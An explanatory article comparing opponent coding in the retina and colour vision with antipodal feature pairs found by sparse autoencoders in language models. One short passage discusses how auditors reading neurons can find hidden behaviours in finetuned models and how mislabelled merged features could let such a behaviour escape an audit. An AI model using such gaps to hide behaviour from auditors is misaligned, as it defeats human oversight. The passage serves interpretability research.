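# Opponent coding in brains and paired features in language models: how networks represent signed quantities

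## Signed quantities, rectified units and the question of merging

Opponent coding represents a signed quantity with two channels, each of which responds to one direction of change. A signed quantity is one that can lie on either side of a reference value, such as the brightness of an image patch relative to its surroundings, or how favourable or hostile a film review is. A single nerve cell has difficulty representing such a quantity because it signals largely by how fast it fires, and its firing rate cannot fall below zero. Nervous systems often get round this with paired cells, such as the ON and OFF cells of the retina, which respond to increases and decreases in light. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have found similar-looking pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions. The similarity may be real, or it may come from the methods used to find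 the features, and the answer affects what one can say a model represents.

### Splitting a number into two non-negative parts

Rectification passes on values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of zero, this is the function max(x, 0), called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A rectifying unit leaves 3 unchanged but turns 0, −2 and −7 all into 0. It loses the negative half of a signed quantity, so an output of zero can mean that the input was at the reference value or anywhere below it.

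A second unit that rectifies −x recovers the missing half:

f₊ = max(x, 0)  and  f₋ = max(−x, 0)

Both parts are zero or positive, including the one that mathematicians call the negative part. Their difference returns the original number and their sum returns its size:

x = f₊ − f₋  and  |x| = f₊ + f₋

| x | f₊ | f₋ | f₊ − f₋ | f₊ + f₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

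Other pairs of non-negative numbers, such as 5 and 2, also have a difference of 3. The rectified split, in which one channel is always silent, has the smallest sum of all such pairs (3, compared with 7 for 5 and 2). A smaller sum matters in any system that penalizes activity, including the interpretability tools described below.

### Directions, neurons and dictionaries

Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both parts read from the stream by a linear projection and write to it by adding their result, according to an account on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability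 papers from Anthropic.

Each hidden unit of an MLP, called a neuron, computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat neurons as ready-made steering vectors. An activation of 2 adds 2w, and an activation of −2 would add −2w, provided the neuron's activation can be negative.

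Much interpretability work studies directions instead of single neurons. In the usual picture, described by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network's state is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the amount of that feature present. In the residual stream, these directions have no reason to line up with individual entries of the vector, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give an identical model. The picture also allows the amounts to be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) emphasize this in *AbsTopK* with the example of a gender direction, where the sign of the coefficient can determine whether "king" or "queen" fits the context.

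Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two features with a cosine similarity close to −1 form an antipodal pair.

Finding feature directions is hard, partly because a space of n dimensions has room for far more than n directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition for a network's use of this room to hold more features than it has dimensions. The common tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Write h for the activation vector, z for the list of the SAE's units (its latents) and ĥ for the reconstruction.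 Then

z = ReLU(E h + b)  and  ĥ = D z + c

where b and c are fixed offsets, or biases. Each row of the encoder matrix E is the direction that one latent reads, and the matching column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that it writes. Training reduces the squared difference between ĥ and h while a penalty on activity, or a cap on the number of active latents, holds most of z at zero. The dictionaries are large: Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ones with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on vectors of 2,048 numbers.

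### Where rectification occurs

The residual stream is a running sum of vectors with no rectifier, so the coefficient along any direction can be positive at one token and negative at the next. One direction is therefore enough to represent one signed quantity.

Whether an MLP neuron can carry both signs depends on its activation function. A ReLU neuron can add w but never −w. Smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU let some negative signal through, and models use it. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers at MIT and Red Hat AI zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons, and the models did much worse on grammar tests.

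Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply the output of a smooth function by a second number that can be positive or negative, so the activation can have either sign. The best-known gated design is SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among its users, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) adds OLMo, along with Gemma, which uses a closely related design. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so with negative activations, by adding −w. The negative side also has a substantial effect. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal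 and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a Qwen model had most of their downstream influence at the two extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd.

So in a model of this kind, neither the stream nor the neurons force a signed quantity into two channels, but a standard SAE does, because its ReLU removes negative values. The common variants remove them too. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two of them, JumpReLU, which passes a value only where it exceeds a learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps the K largest values. Zhu and colleagues derived all three activation functions from sparse coding, the older problem of building data from a few dictionary elements, and each derivation needs the extra condition that no coefficient be negative. When K is small compared with the dictionary, TopK hardly needs a ReLU to meet this condition, because the K largest values are nearly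 always positive and a strongly negative value ranks last.

Sparse coding itself has no such condition. Its classical form has signed coefficients, as Wieciech and colleagues point out, and Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls non-negativity a common but non-essential choice. (Some recent SAEs, the signed dictionaries, drop it.)

Suppose that an activation vector contains xd, where d is a direction of length one, and leave aside the biases of a standard SAE. A latent that reads and writes along d contributes f₊d, which is 3d when x = 3 but zero when x = −2. To reconstruct negative values, the dictionary needs a second latent that reads and writes along −d and contributes f₋(−d). The two contributions add up to (f₊ − f₋)d, which equals xd. The dictionary therefore uses two latents, with a cosine of −1, for what the model represents as one signed number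 along one direction.

### Three readings of an antipodal pair

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. The pairs were mostly among dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Such a pair could be one of three things.

A pair of latents could be the two halves of one signed quantity that the model uses. Later layers would then respond to the coefficient as a single number, with one effect on the output when it rises and the opposite effect when it falls. Sun and colleagues found a possible example in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, where a pair's combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. They also removed the subspace of the dense latents from the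 activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned almost no dense latents. This is good evidence that the activity in that subspace was not an artifact of the original SAE. It is weaker evidence that the model represents a signed quantity there, since a model can have plenty of activity along a line without treating any point on it as zero.

The pair could also come from the SAE splitting a single variable in two. Dorrell solved the case of an SAE with a single number to encode. If the number sits at its minimum more than half the time, the best dictionary has one latent for it. Otherwise, the best dictionary has two, pointing in opposite directions. The threshold of one half holds when the penalty on activity is small. The number doesn't need a meaningful sign for this to happen. Suppose a hypothetical variable counts a token's position from 0 to 1,000, with all positions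 equally common. The SAE encodes the count relative to its own bias, which in this case settles at the median, so one latent fires for positions above 500 and the other for positions below. Someone reading the dictionary would find a "late" feature and an "early" feature, even though the model has only a single increasing count.

The last possibility is that two unrelated features share a line because this saves space. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions and read them back through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two antipodal pairs. The ReLU limits the interference within each pair. If feature A lies along d and feature B along −d, and A alone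 is present with strength 2, the readout for A gives 2 and the readout for B gives −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. The features cancel only when both are present. If they are independent and each is present a fifth of the time, that happens on 4 per cent of inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether large models pack features this way. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including some he helped find. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between, expecting this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The pairs that Sun and colleagues describe are in the residual stream, so on that view shared lines could still explain them. Wieciech and colleagues give another reason for caution. In a blinded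 audit of individual latents, they rarely found a nameable opposition between the two sides, either in their own signed dictionary or in any of the SAEs they compared it with.

Geometry cannot distinguish these readings, because each produces a cosine near −1. Two of them can also be true at once, because a non-negative SAE splits a line in two whether or not the model uses that line as a signed quantity. Other evidence can help, such as how the model behaves when an experimenter moves the coefficient through zero, whether the pair merges into one latent when the dictionary allows negative values, and whether the texts at the two ends are related.

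### What merging changes

Merging two one-sided features means replacing them with a single signed coefficient, the first feature's activation minus the second's, before describing, counting or testing them.

Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a dictionary needs H latents and a share p of the features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs H(1 − p/2). With 32,768 latents and a tenth of the features in pairs, that is about 31,130; with every feature in a pair, it is half the original number. The choice of whether to merge also affects counts of neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. If a neuron has one clear job at each pole and the two jobs are unrelated, it counts as two successes in a count of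 poles but as a mixed case in a count of whole neurons.

Merging paired latents can change descriptions and test results more than it changes feature counts. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that seems to mean "this statement is true" but misses its opposite. The latent is 0 both when the model has no leaning and when it has coded the statement as false, whereas the merged coefficient would be 0 in the first case and, say, −2 in the second. Similarly, if the merged coefficient is 3 on half of the tokens and −3 on the rest, each latent has a mean activation of 1.5, and a report could list two moderately active features where the model has one strongly varying quantity with a mean of zero. Switching off only one of the latents leaves the other half of the quantity in place, so the test can understate how much the model depends on that quantity. Sun and colleagues avoided this in their entropy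 experiments by removing all variation along a latent's direction, both positive and negative, and by testing one latent from each pair.

Merging the wrong pair of features also causes errors. If the features for contracts and recipes happen to lie on the same line, a merged coefficient represents every recipe as a strongly negative contract, and a text that contains both can come out near zero. The merged label is then likely to describe only the pole with the more obvious meaning, and the other pole could be the one that matters in an audit. Shone and Dunlap report that reading individual neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, but an auditor who relies on merged labels will miss a behaviour whose feature has been labelled as the absence of something harmless.

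## Recordings and blocking experiments on ON and OFF cells

The best-known opponent code is in the retina. Researchers have traced its wiring from the photoreceptors to the cortex, and they can use a drug to block one channel while the other keeps working. Keffer Hartline discovered ON and OFF cells by recording from single fibres of the optic nerve while he shone a light into the eye. Some fibres fired when the light came on, some when it went off, and some at both moments. Later experiments with spots on a lit background changed this description, as the neuroscientist Peter Schiller explains in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. An ON cell fires for a spot brighter than the background, and an OFF cell fires for a darker one.

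### From photoreceptor to optic nerve

Photoreceptors signal with a graded voltage rather than spikes. The voltage can move in either direction, so a single photoreceptor can represent both brightening and dimming. Light makes the inside of the cell more negative (hyperpolarizes it), and darkness makes it less negative (depolarizes it). Depolarized photoreceptors release the neurotransmitter glutamate, so they release it continuously in the dark and release less in the light.

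The signal splits at the next cells in the chain, the bipolar cells. Each cone, the type of photoreceptor used in daylight, connects to at least one ON and one OFF bipolar cell. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* (Ichinose and Habib, 2022) explains that both receive the same glutamate but have different receptors for it. OFF bipolar cells have ionotropic receptors, which are themselves channels that open when glutamate binds. Glutamate depolarizes these cells, so they keep the photoreceptor's sign. ON bipolar cells have a metabotropic receptor called mGluR6, which acts through a chain of reactions inside the cell. When glutamate binds to it, a channel called TRPM1 closes and the cell hyperpolarizes. When light reduces the glutamate, the channel opens and the cell depolarizes.

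| | Photoreceptor | Glutamate | OFF bipolar cell | ON bipolar cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light decreases | depolarizes | increases | depolarizes | hyperpolarizes |
| Light increases | hyperpolarizes | decreases | hyperpolarizes | depolarizes |

If x is the brightness of a spot relative to its surroundings, the ON bipolar cell carries x and the OFF bipolar cell carries −x. Both signals are still graded voltages that can go up or down, and most of the rectification happens at the next synapse. *Adaptive feature detection from differential processing in parallel retinal pathways* (Ozuysal, Kastner and Baccus, 2018) models the salamander retina with the threshold at the bipolar cell's output terminal. The retina makes an inverted copy of the signal and then cuts off the low end of both versions, much as a standard SAE does with an antipodal pair.

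The bipolar cells pass their signals to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. OFF bipolar cells contact OFF ganglion cells in the outer half of a layer of connections, and ON bipolar cells contact ON ganglion cells in the inner half. Schiller adds that the ON ganglion cells of a given type are evenly spaced across the retina, as are the OFF cells, but the two arrangements are independent of each other.

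Light at the centre of an ON ganglion cell's receptive field (the patch of the scene that affects the cell) excites the cell, and light in the surrounding ring reduces that response. An OFF cell has the opposite arrangement. Both types therefore signal brightness relative to a local reference value, so the same grey patch can count as bright beside black and as dark beside white.

Each channel includes many types of cell. Ichinose and Habib count about 15 types of bipolar cell and dozens of types of ganglion cell. Many of these come in ON and OFF versions, while some ganglion cells combine the two signals. Most of the ganglion cells that serve conscious vision send their axons to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus that keeps ON and OFF signals largely separate. The two signals converge in the primary visual cortex (V1).

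### How cortical cells combine the channels

In experiments on anaesthetized cats published in 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the spikes of single V1 cells while they projected spots and bars of light onto a screen. Some cells, which they called simple cells, had receptive fields made up of side-by-side ON and OFF strips. Light in an ON strip made the cell fire. Light in an OFF strip suppressed firing, and the cell fired when that light went off. Two spots in the same strip reinforced each other, but a spot in an ON strip and a spot in an OFF strip cancelled. Hubel and Wiesel could therefore use a map of the strips to predict which bar would drive the cell best. Complex cells had no such map and responded to a bar at their preferred angle almost anywhere in the receptive field.

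The strips probably arise because several LGN cells with receptive fields in a row connect to one simple cell. This explains what excites the cell, but not what happens when the opposite contrast appears, such as a dark spot in an ON strip. The excitation might stop, or other cells might inhibit the simple cell. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish by recording spikes, because the cell is silent in both cases.

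In 1988, David Ferster recorded the voltage inside simple cells in cats, passing current through the electrode to make either the excitatory or the inhibitory inputs stand out. In an ON strip, turning a light on produced excitation and turning it off produced inhibition. In an OFF strip, the effects were reversed. Judith Hirsch and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 1998 with whole-cell recording, in which a glass pipette seals onto the cell's membrane and picks up small changes in voltage. They flashed bright and dark squares at the same points in a simple cell's receptive field. Where a bright square excited the cell, a dark one inhibited it, and vice versa.

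This arrangement is called push-pull. In an ON strip, the push is excitation from ON cells and the pull is inhibition driven by the OFF channel. The pull needs an extra cell, because axons from the LGN only excite their targets. An inhibitory neuron in the cortex has to convert the OFF signal into a subtraction. With f₊ and f₋ for the activity of the ON and OFF channels, as in the previous section, the strip's effect on the simple cell's voltage is roughly

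f₊ − f₋ = x

In an OFF strip, the effect is f₋ − f₊, or −x. Suppose a simple cell has one strip of each kind, and a uniform bright patch with x = 3 covers both. The ON strip contributes 3, the OFF strip contributes −3, and the cell does not respond. Without the pull, the OFF strip would contribute 0 and the total would be 3, so the cell would respond to a patch with no edge in it. Push-pull thus lets the cell add light and dark almost linearly, even though its inputs are rectified.

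The simple cell's firing rate can't go below zero, so its spikes rectify the result again. The cortex therefore needs a second simple cell, with the ON and OFF strips exchanged, to represent the negative values.

Complex cells combine the same channels differently. They receive input from simple cells, and their ON and OFF regions overlap, so many of them respond to both a light bar and a dark bar in the same place. Their response is closer to the sum, f₊ + f₋ = |x|, than to the difference. For x = 3 and x = −3, a simple cell's voltage moves in opposite directions, while an idealized complex cell gives the same response to both. One pair of channels can therefore supply a signed quantity to one cell and an unsigned measure of contrast to another. Whether two channels work as one signed quantity depends partly on the cells that receive their output, so recording from the channels alone is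 not enough to determine it.

### Blocking the ON channel

Because the two kinds of bipolar cell differ chemically, experimenters can block one kind selectively. A synthetic molecule called APB imitates glutamate at the mGluR6 receptor, so it holds ON bipolar cells in their dark state regardless of the light. It hardly affects OFF bipolar cells. Malcolm Slaughter and Robert Miller showed this in the retinas of mudpuppies and rabbits.

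Schiller (1982, *Central connections of the retinal ON and OFF pathways*) then infused APB into the eyes of rhesus monkeys while recording from the LGN and V1. ON cells in the LGN stopped responding, while OFF cells responded almost as before, with their surrounds intact. Cells in V1 lost their responses to the light edge of a moving bar. A complex cell that had fired for both edges now fired only for the dark one, which is direct evidence that both channels feed such cells.

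In Schiller's blocking experiment, the cells kept their preferences for the angle and direction of the bar. Ichinose and Habib treat the arrangement of ON and OFF regions as crucial to orientation tuning. The two positions are compatible if the regions normally work together but a row of OFF inputs is enough to make a cell prefer one angle. Schiller's result rules out only the stronger claim that orientation tuning requires both channels.

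In 1986 Schiller, Julie Sandell and John Maunsell tested how blocking the ON pathway affects vision. They trained rhesus monkeys on detection and discrimination tasks and then injected APB into the eye. The blockade wore off, so each monkey could serve as its own comparison. The monkeys became much worse at detecting spots brighter than the background but could still detect darker ones. Their contrast sensitivity also fell considerably. Their perception of shape, colour, flicker, movement and depth was only mildly impaired, though they took longer to make these discriminations.

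Schiller's lecture gives figures for a task of this kind, in which a monkey looked at a fixation point until a lighter or darker spot appeared at one of several places. The monkey earned a drop of apple juice for moving its eyes to the spot.

| Target | Correct, normal | Correct, with APB | Mean reaction time, normal | Mean reaction time, with APB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter spot | over 90% | slightly above chance | 253 ms | 406 ms |
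| Darker spot | about 95% | about 95% | 249 ms | 251 ms |

The OFF cells were still working when the monkeys failed to find bright spots. Light at the centre of an OFF cell's receptive field lowers its firing, so a monkey could in principle have found the spot from a local drop in OFF activity, but it rarely did. A drop below the resting rate seems to be a poor substitute for a burst of spikes, at least when an animal has to find a small target quickly.

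Once the monkeys' eyes had adapted to the dark, APB gave them great difficulty with both brighter and darker spots, and their reaction times more than tripled on the few trials they got right. This happens because rods, the photoreceptors used at night, connect almost entirely to a single kind of bipolar cell, the ON type. The rod signal splits later, when an amacrine cell (a cell that makes connections within the retina) excites the ON channel through an electrical junction and inhibits the OFF channel through a chemical synapse. APB acts after the split in daylight, so it blocks only the ON channel, but at night it acts before the split and blocks the signal to both channels.

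Even in daylight, the channels are not completely independent. Amacrine cells carry inhibition from one to the other, so silencing the ON channel can also release the OFF channel from suppression. *Effects of the Concomitant Activation of ON and OFF Retinal Ganglion Cells* reports that visual stimulation still produced strong activity in the LGN when the ON channel was blocked, as measured by a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The paper interprets this as evidence that the ON pathway normally inhibits OFF bipolar cells. The protein is a coarse measure, though, because it does not show when a cell fired or which contrast it responded to.

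The nearest equivalent of APB in a language model is setting one latent of an antipodal pair to zero. But APB acts on cells that carry the signal in the animal, whereas the latent belongs to the SAE. Removing the positive latent's contribution amounts to replacing every positive x in the residual stream with 0, so the model would lose the positive values and keep the negative ones even if it represented x with a single signed number. A one-sided loss is therefore good evidence for two channels in the retina, but not in a language model.

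### People born without a working ON pathway

People with the complete form of congenital stationary night blindness lack a working ON pathway from birth. Their photoreceptors and OFF bipolar cells work, but their ON bipolar cells cannot respond normally to changes in glutamate. Known causes of the condition include mutations in the genes for mGluR6 and TRPM1.

These people see much better than the monkey results might suggest. *Congenital Stationary Night Blindness* (Katta, de Guimaraes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 122 patients, 62 with the complete form and the rest with the incomplete form, which disturbs both ON and OFF bipolar cells. Visual acuity did not differ significantly between the two forms. The mean was 0.46 logMAR, so the patients needed letters almost three times as large as someone with standard vision would need. About half of all the patients met the British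 acuity standard for driving. Only 66 per cent of those with the complete form reported night blindness, but this probably understates how common it is, because many patients were young children when doctors first saw them.

The forms may differ more in daily life than on an eye chart. An entry at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) cites 2013 research by Bijveld and colleagues that found the incomplete form restricts patients more. Partial damage to both channels may therefore limit a person more than the loss of one.

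Measurements of single patients show the one-sided loss more directly. Barnes, Alexander and Fishman (2002) recorded electrical responses from the visual cortex of a night-blind man, which came late when the light increased but on time when it decreased. According to FindZebra's *Night Blindness, Congenital Stationary, Type 1b*, later genetic tests found a mutation in both copies of his mGluR6 gene. *Night blindness and abnormal cone electroretinogram ON responses in patients with mutations* (Dryja and McGee, 2005) reports that the eyes of patients with such mutations had a much weaker ON response and a nearly normal OFF response. Yet when objects suddenly appeared on a grey background, the patients noticed no delay in seeing white ones compared with black ones.

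Several things could explain why the monkeys did so much worse with bright targets than the patients. The patients had a lifetime to adapt, whereas the monkeys lost the ON channel suddenly. A person's impression of delay is also a less sensitive test than a reaction time and could easily miss a difference of a few tens of milliseconds. Finally, a bright object excites OFF cells just outside its border by putting light into their surrounds. A brain that had never received ON signals might learn to use this activity to see bright things.

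The loss can still be severe. Cammack, Whight and colleagues (2016), in *Psychophysical measures of visual function and everyday perceptual experience*, tested a 78-year-old man with mutations in both copies of the gene. In the dark he was 30,000 times less sensitive to light than people with normal vision and showed no sign of rod vision. When the experimenters tested his cones separately, he needed about 300 times as much light as normal. He had trouble seeing into the shaded parts of a bright scene. In dim places he could make out only highlights, such as reflections and points of light, and used them to find his way. In one test he could not distinguish a flickering blue target from its orange background but noticed "darker blotches" where the target was. Blue-sensitive cones send their signals mainly through the ON pathway, so the remaining signal may have reached him through OFF cells.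 He was also very short-sighted and had some retinal damage, which makes it harder to attribute all of the loss to the ON pathway.

### Asymmetries between ON and OFF cells

Real ON and OFF cells differ in number, size, speed and linearity, so they are not the exact mirror images that the formulas for f₊ and f₋ describe. In 2002 E. J. Chichilnisky and Rachel Kalmar recorded from dozens of ganglion cells at a time in pieces of macaque retina while showing them a randomly flickering pattern. They compared ON and OFF cells that were probably both parasol cells, a type with large receptive fields and brief responses. The ON cells' receptive fields were about 20 per cent wider. If both types cover the retina equally well, this implies about 44 per cent more OFF cells, because area grows with the square of width (1.2² = 1.44). *Understanding contrast perception in amblyopia* also describes OFF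 cells as more numerous than ON cells, with smaller and more densely branched dendrites, and suggests that this reflects the greater amount of dark contrast in natural scenes.

Chichilnisky and Kalmar also found that ON cells reached their peak response 10 to 20 per cent sooner than OFF cells and responded more linearly. An ON cell's firing fell noticeably when the light decreased, so it carried some information about both signs. The OFF cells were more strongly rectified and carried little information about increases in light. The split into one channel for each sign is therefore only approximate.

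These differences do not hold for every type of cell. Ichinose and Habib describe recordings from three pairs of ganglion cell types. In one pair the ON cells had larger receptive fields and briefer responses than the OFF cells, in another they had smaller fields and more sustained responses, and in the third the two were similar. In cat V1, OFF signals arrive before ON signals, whereas in the macaque retina the ON cells are faster. Cells driven by the OFF channel also predominate in parts of V1 in cats and macaques. But the preference for dark depends on the stimulus. In cats, large, long-lasting stimuli produce stronger ON responses, and small, fast ones produce stronger OFF responses.

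ON and OFF cells can respond to different things. Krueppel (2023) studied how ganglion cells in the primate retina react when one image replaces another, as happens with each eye movement. The ON cells' responses to simple steps in brightness could explain their behaviour. Two types of OFF cell were also sensitive to whether the image had changed, which their responses to simple flashes did not predict. A cell's sign can also change. *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On* describes ganglion cells that switch from OFF to ON responses when the image shifts in the periphery. With APB in the retina, the cells remained OFF.

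The retina uses at least one asymmetry between its ON and OFF channels. Ozuysal and colleagues recorded from salamander cells that receive input from both. When the contrast of a flickering light rose, the cells' responses shifted towards faster flicker, by 5.7 Hz per unit of contrast. With APB the shift fell to 0.7 Hz per unit of contrast, although the cells still adjusted their sensitivity, delay and average voltage as usual. In the researchers' model, the shift was best explained by a difference in threshold between the two channels, which makes the balance between them change with contrast. The balance would stay the same if the channels were exact mirror images.

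Unequal response strengths complicate merging an ON and an OFF channel into one signed value. If the OFF channel responds 1.5 times as strongly as the ON channel, then x = 2 gives an ON response of 2, and x = −2 gives an OFF response of 3. Subtracting OFF from ON gives 2 and −3, which have the right signs but not comparable sizes, so anyone merging the channels has to rescale them first. A test for opponent codes also should not require the two sides to match exactly, because ON and OFF responses in the retina would not meet that requirement.

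### The same split in flies

Insects evolved a similar arrangement with different synapses. In the fruit fly, the cells that receive signals from the photoreceptors all hyperpolarize when light comes on, and the ON channel inverts the signal one synapse later. Molina-Obando, Vargas-Fique and colleagues (2019), in *ON selectivity in the Drosophila visual system is a multisynaptic process*, traced the inversion to chloride channels that open when glutamate binds and inhibit the receiving cell. The fly uses the same transmitter as the vertebrate retina but a different receptor. Receptors for GABA, another inhibitory transmitter, also contribute.

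In the fly, a high dose of picrotoxin, which blocks both kinds of receptor, abolished ON responses and spared OFF responses, much as APB does in a monkey. Molina-Obando and colleagues also abolished ON responses by removing the glutamate-gated channel from the whole brain. The responses survived when they removed it only from individual cell types that receive the signal, because other synapses also helped to invert the sign.

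## Colour opponency: what cells measure and what people see

The names of the ON and OFF channels match what they measure, which is brightness above or below the surroundings. Colour is less straightforward because the retina contains pairs of cells with opposite responses to colour, and people also experience certain colours as opposites, but the two sets of opposites lie along different axes. For decades, textbooks nonetheless treated the cells as the explanation of the experience.

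### Hering's argument and hue cancellation

Cones come in three types, labelled L, M and S because they are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. People can match any hue by mixing three lights, and Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz inferred from this that the eye has three types of receptor.

The physiologist Ewald Hering thought this account was incomplete. People see reddish blues (violet) and reddish yellows (orange), but no colour looks reddish green or yellowish blue. If the brain just mixed three primaries, a colour should be able to look red and green at once. Hering concluded that red and green are opposite states of one process, yellow and blue of a second, and white and black of a third. In his account, red, green, yellow and blue are the unique hues, which contain no trace of any other hue, and all other hues are mixtures of them.

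Adding green light to a reddish light first weakens the redness, then cancels it, then makes the light look greenish, according to D. H. Krantz, quoted in *Geometry of color perception. Part 2*. When the light looks neither red nor green, it may look yellow, blue or colourless. Redness and greenness therefore behave like positive and negative values of one number.

Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, used this crossover to measure the number. To find how yellow a light of a single wavelength looked, they added blue light of a fixed wavelength until the observer reported that the mixture looked neither yellow nor blue, though it could still look red or green. The energy of the added blue light gave the strength of the yellow response. They measured blueness by adding yellow, redness by adding green and greenness by adding red. They repeated this across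 the spectrum and obtained two signed curves for each of two observers.

| Appearance, from short to long wavelengths | Red (+) or green (−) | Yellow (+) or blue (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Violet | + | − |
| Pure blue | 0 | − |
| Blue-green | − | − |
| Pure green | − | 0 |
| Yellow-green | − | + |
| Pure yellow | 0 | + |
| Orange | + | + |

The red–green curve crosses zero twice, because light at the violet end of the spectrum also looks reddish. The two curves also change differently with intensity. Hurvich and Jameson estimated that yellow and blue responses increase by about 20 per cent relative to red and green ones for each tenfold increase in luminance, so an orange that looks equally red and yellow becomes yellower as it gets brighter.

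### Comparing the cones

A single cone cannot distinguish colour from brightness, because a dim light at its preferred wavelength and a stronger light at another wavelength can affect it equally. The visual system gets round this by comparing cones. Let L, M and S stand for how far each cone type's response lies above or below its response to a grey background. Two comparisons dominate the early stages of vision, L − M and S − (L + M). The second is shorthand, because the terms need weights that make grey come out at zero. One simple choice gives

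p = L − M  and  q = S − (L + M)/2

The numbers below are invented. L + M, a rough measure of brightness, is 4 in every row.

| Light compared with the background | L | M | S | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter grey | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| More L, less M | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Less L, more M | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| More S | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Less S | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

Both p and q are signed quantities with a natural zero at grey. A +L−M cell, which L cones excite and M cones inhibit, fires more when p is positive, while a +M−L cell fires more when p is negative.

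### Recordings from the lateral geniculate nucleus

In 1966 Russell De Valois, Israel Abramov and Gerald Jacobs published recordings of how 147 cells in the macaque LGN responded to lights of different wavelengths. Some cells changed their firing in the same direction at every wavelength. Others, the opponent cells, fired faster in one part of the spectrum and slower in another. The researchers sorted the opponent cells into four types named after colours: +R−G (excited by red and inhibited by green), +G−R, +Y−B and +B−Y. These types seemed to match Hering's pairs.

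A later statistical analysis of the 441 response curves from these cells found that three components accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. One rotation of the first two components reproduced the average curves of the red–green and yellow–blue groups. But rotating components does not change the total variation they explain, so the 93 per cent figure cannot establish which axes the cells use. Establishing that requires checking whether the cells cluster around particular directions.

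Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie tested this in 1984, also in the macaque LGN. They varied the colour and brightness of a light in many directions around a fixed white point, and used each cell's responses to work out how much each cone type contributed. In the parvocellular layers, one group of cells compared L with M and had little input from S cones, while the other compared S with a combination of L and M. Cells in the magnocellular layers responded mainly to brightness. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* assigns the S-cone comparison to a third set of layers, the koniocellular layers, and adds that most colour-selective cells in V1 also respond to directions between the axes defined by these two comparisons.

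The same two axes appear in human behaviour. In 1982 Krauskopf, David Williams and David Heeley had people watch a light whose colour flickered along one axis. This made small changes along that axis harder to detect but had little effect on detecting changes along the other. The two axes became known as the cardinal directions of colour space.

Cells on the L−M axis come in four types, with an L or M centre that is either ON or OFF. Most are midget cells, which in central vision have a single L or M cone at the centre of the receptive field and a mixture of cones in the surround. ON cells also respond to increases in brightness, and OFF cells to decreases.

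| Type of cell | Cone inputs | Preferred small spot | Preferred colour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-centre ON | +L−M | bright | L rises relative to M |
| M-centre ON | +M−L | bright | M rises relative to L |
| L-centre OFF | −L+M | dark | M rises relative to L |
| M-centre OFF | −M+L | dark | L rises relative to M |

An L-centre ON cell therefore has two possible partners. The L-centre OFF cell is its opposite in both brightness and colour, and the M-centre ON cell is its opposite only in colour. De Valois came to doubt his colour labels partly because opponent cells also carry brightness information. In 1981 he wrote that he would no longer bet much on the model, as Rezeanu, Neitz and Neitz recount in *How We See Black and White* (2022).

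### Where the two sets of axes diverge

Increasing S alone makes grey look violet, and decreasing it makes grey look yellowish green. Lowering L while raising M produces a blue-green. The cardinal directions therefore differ from Hering's axes, along which these changes would produce pure blue, pure yellow and pure green.

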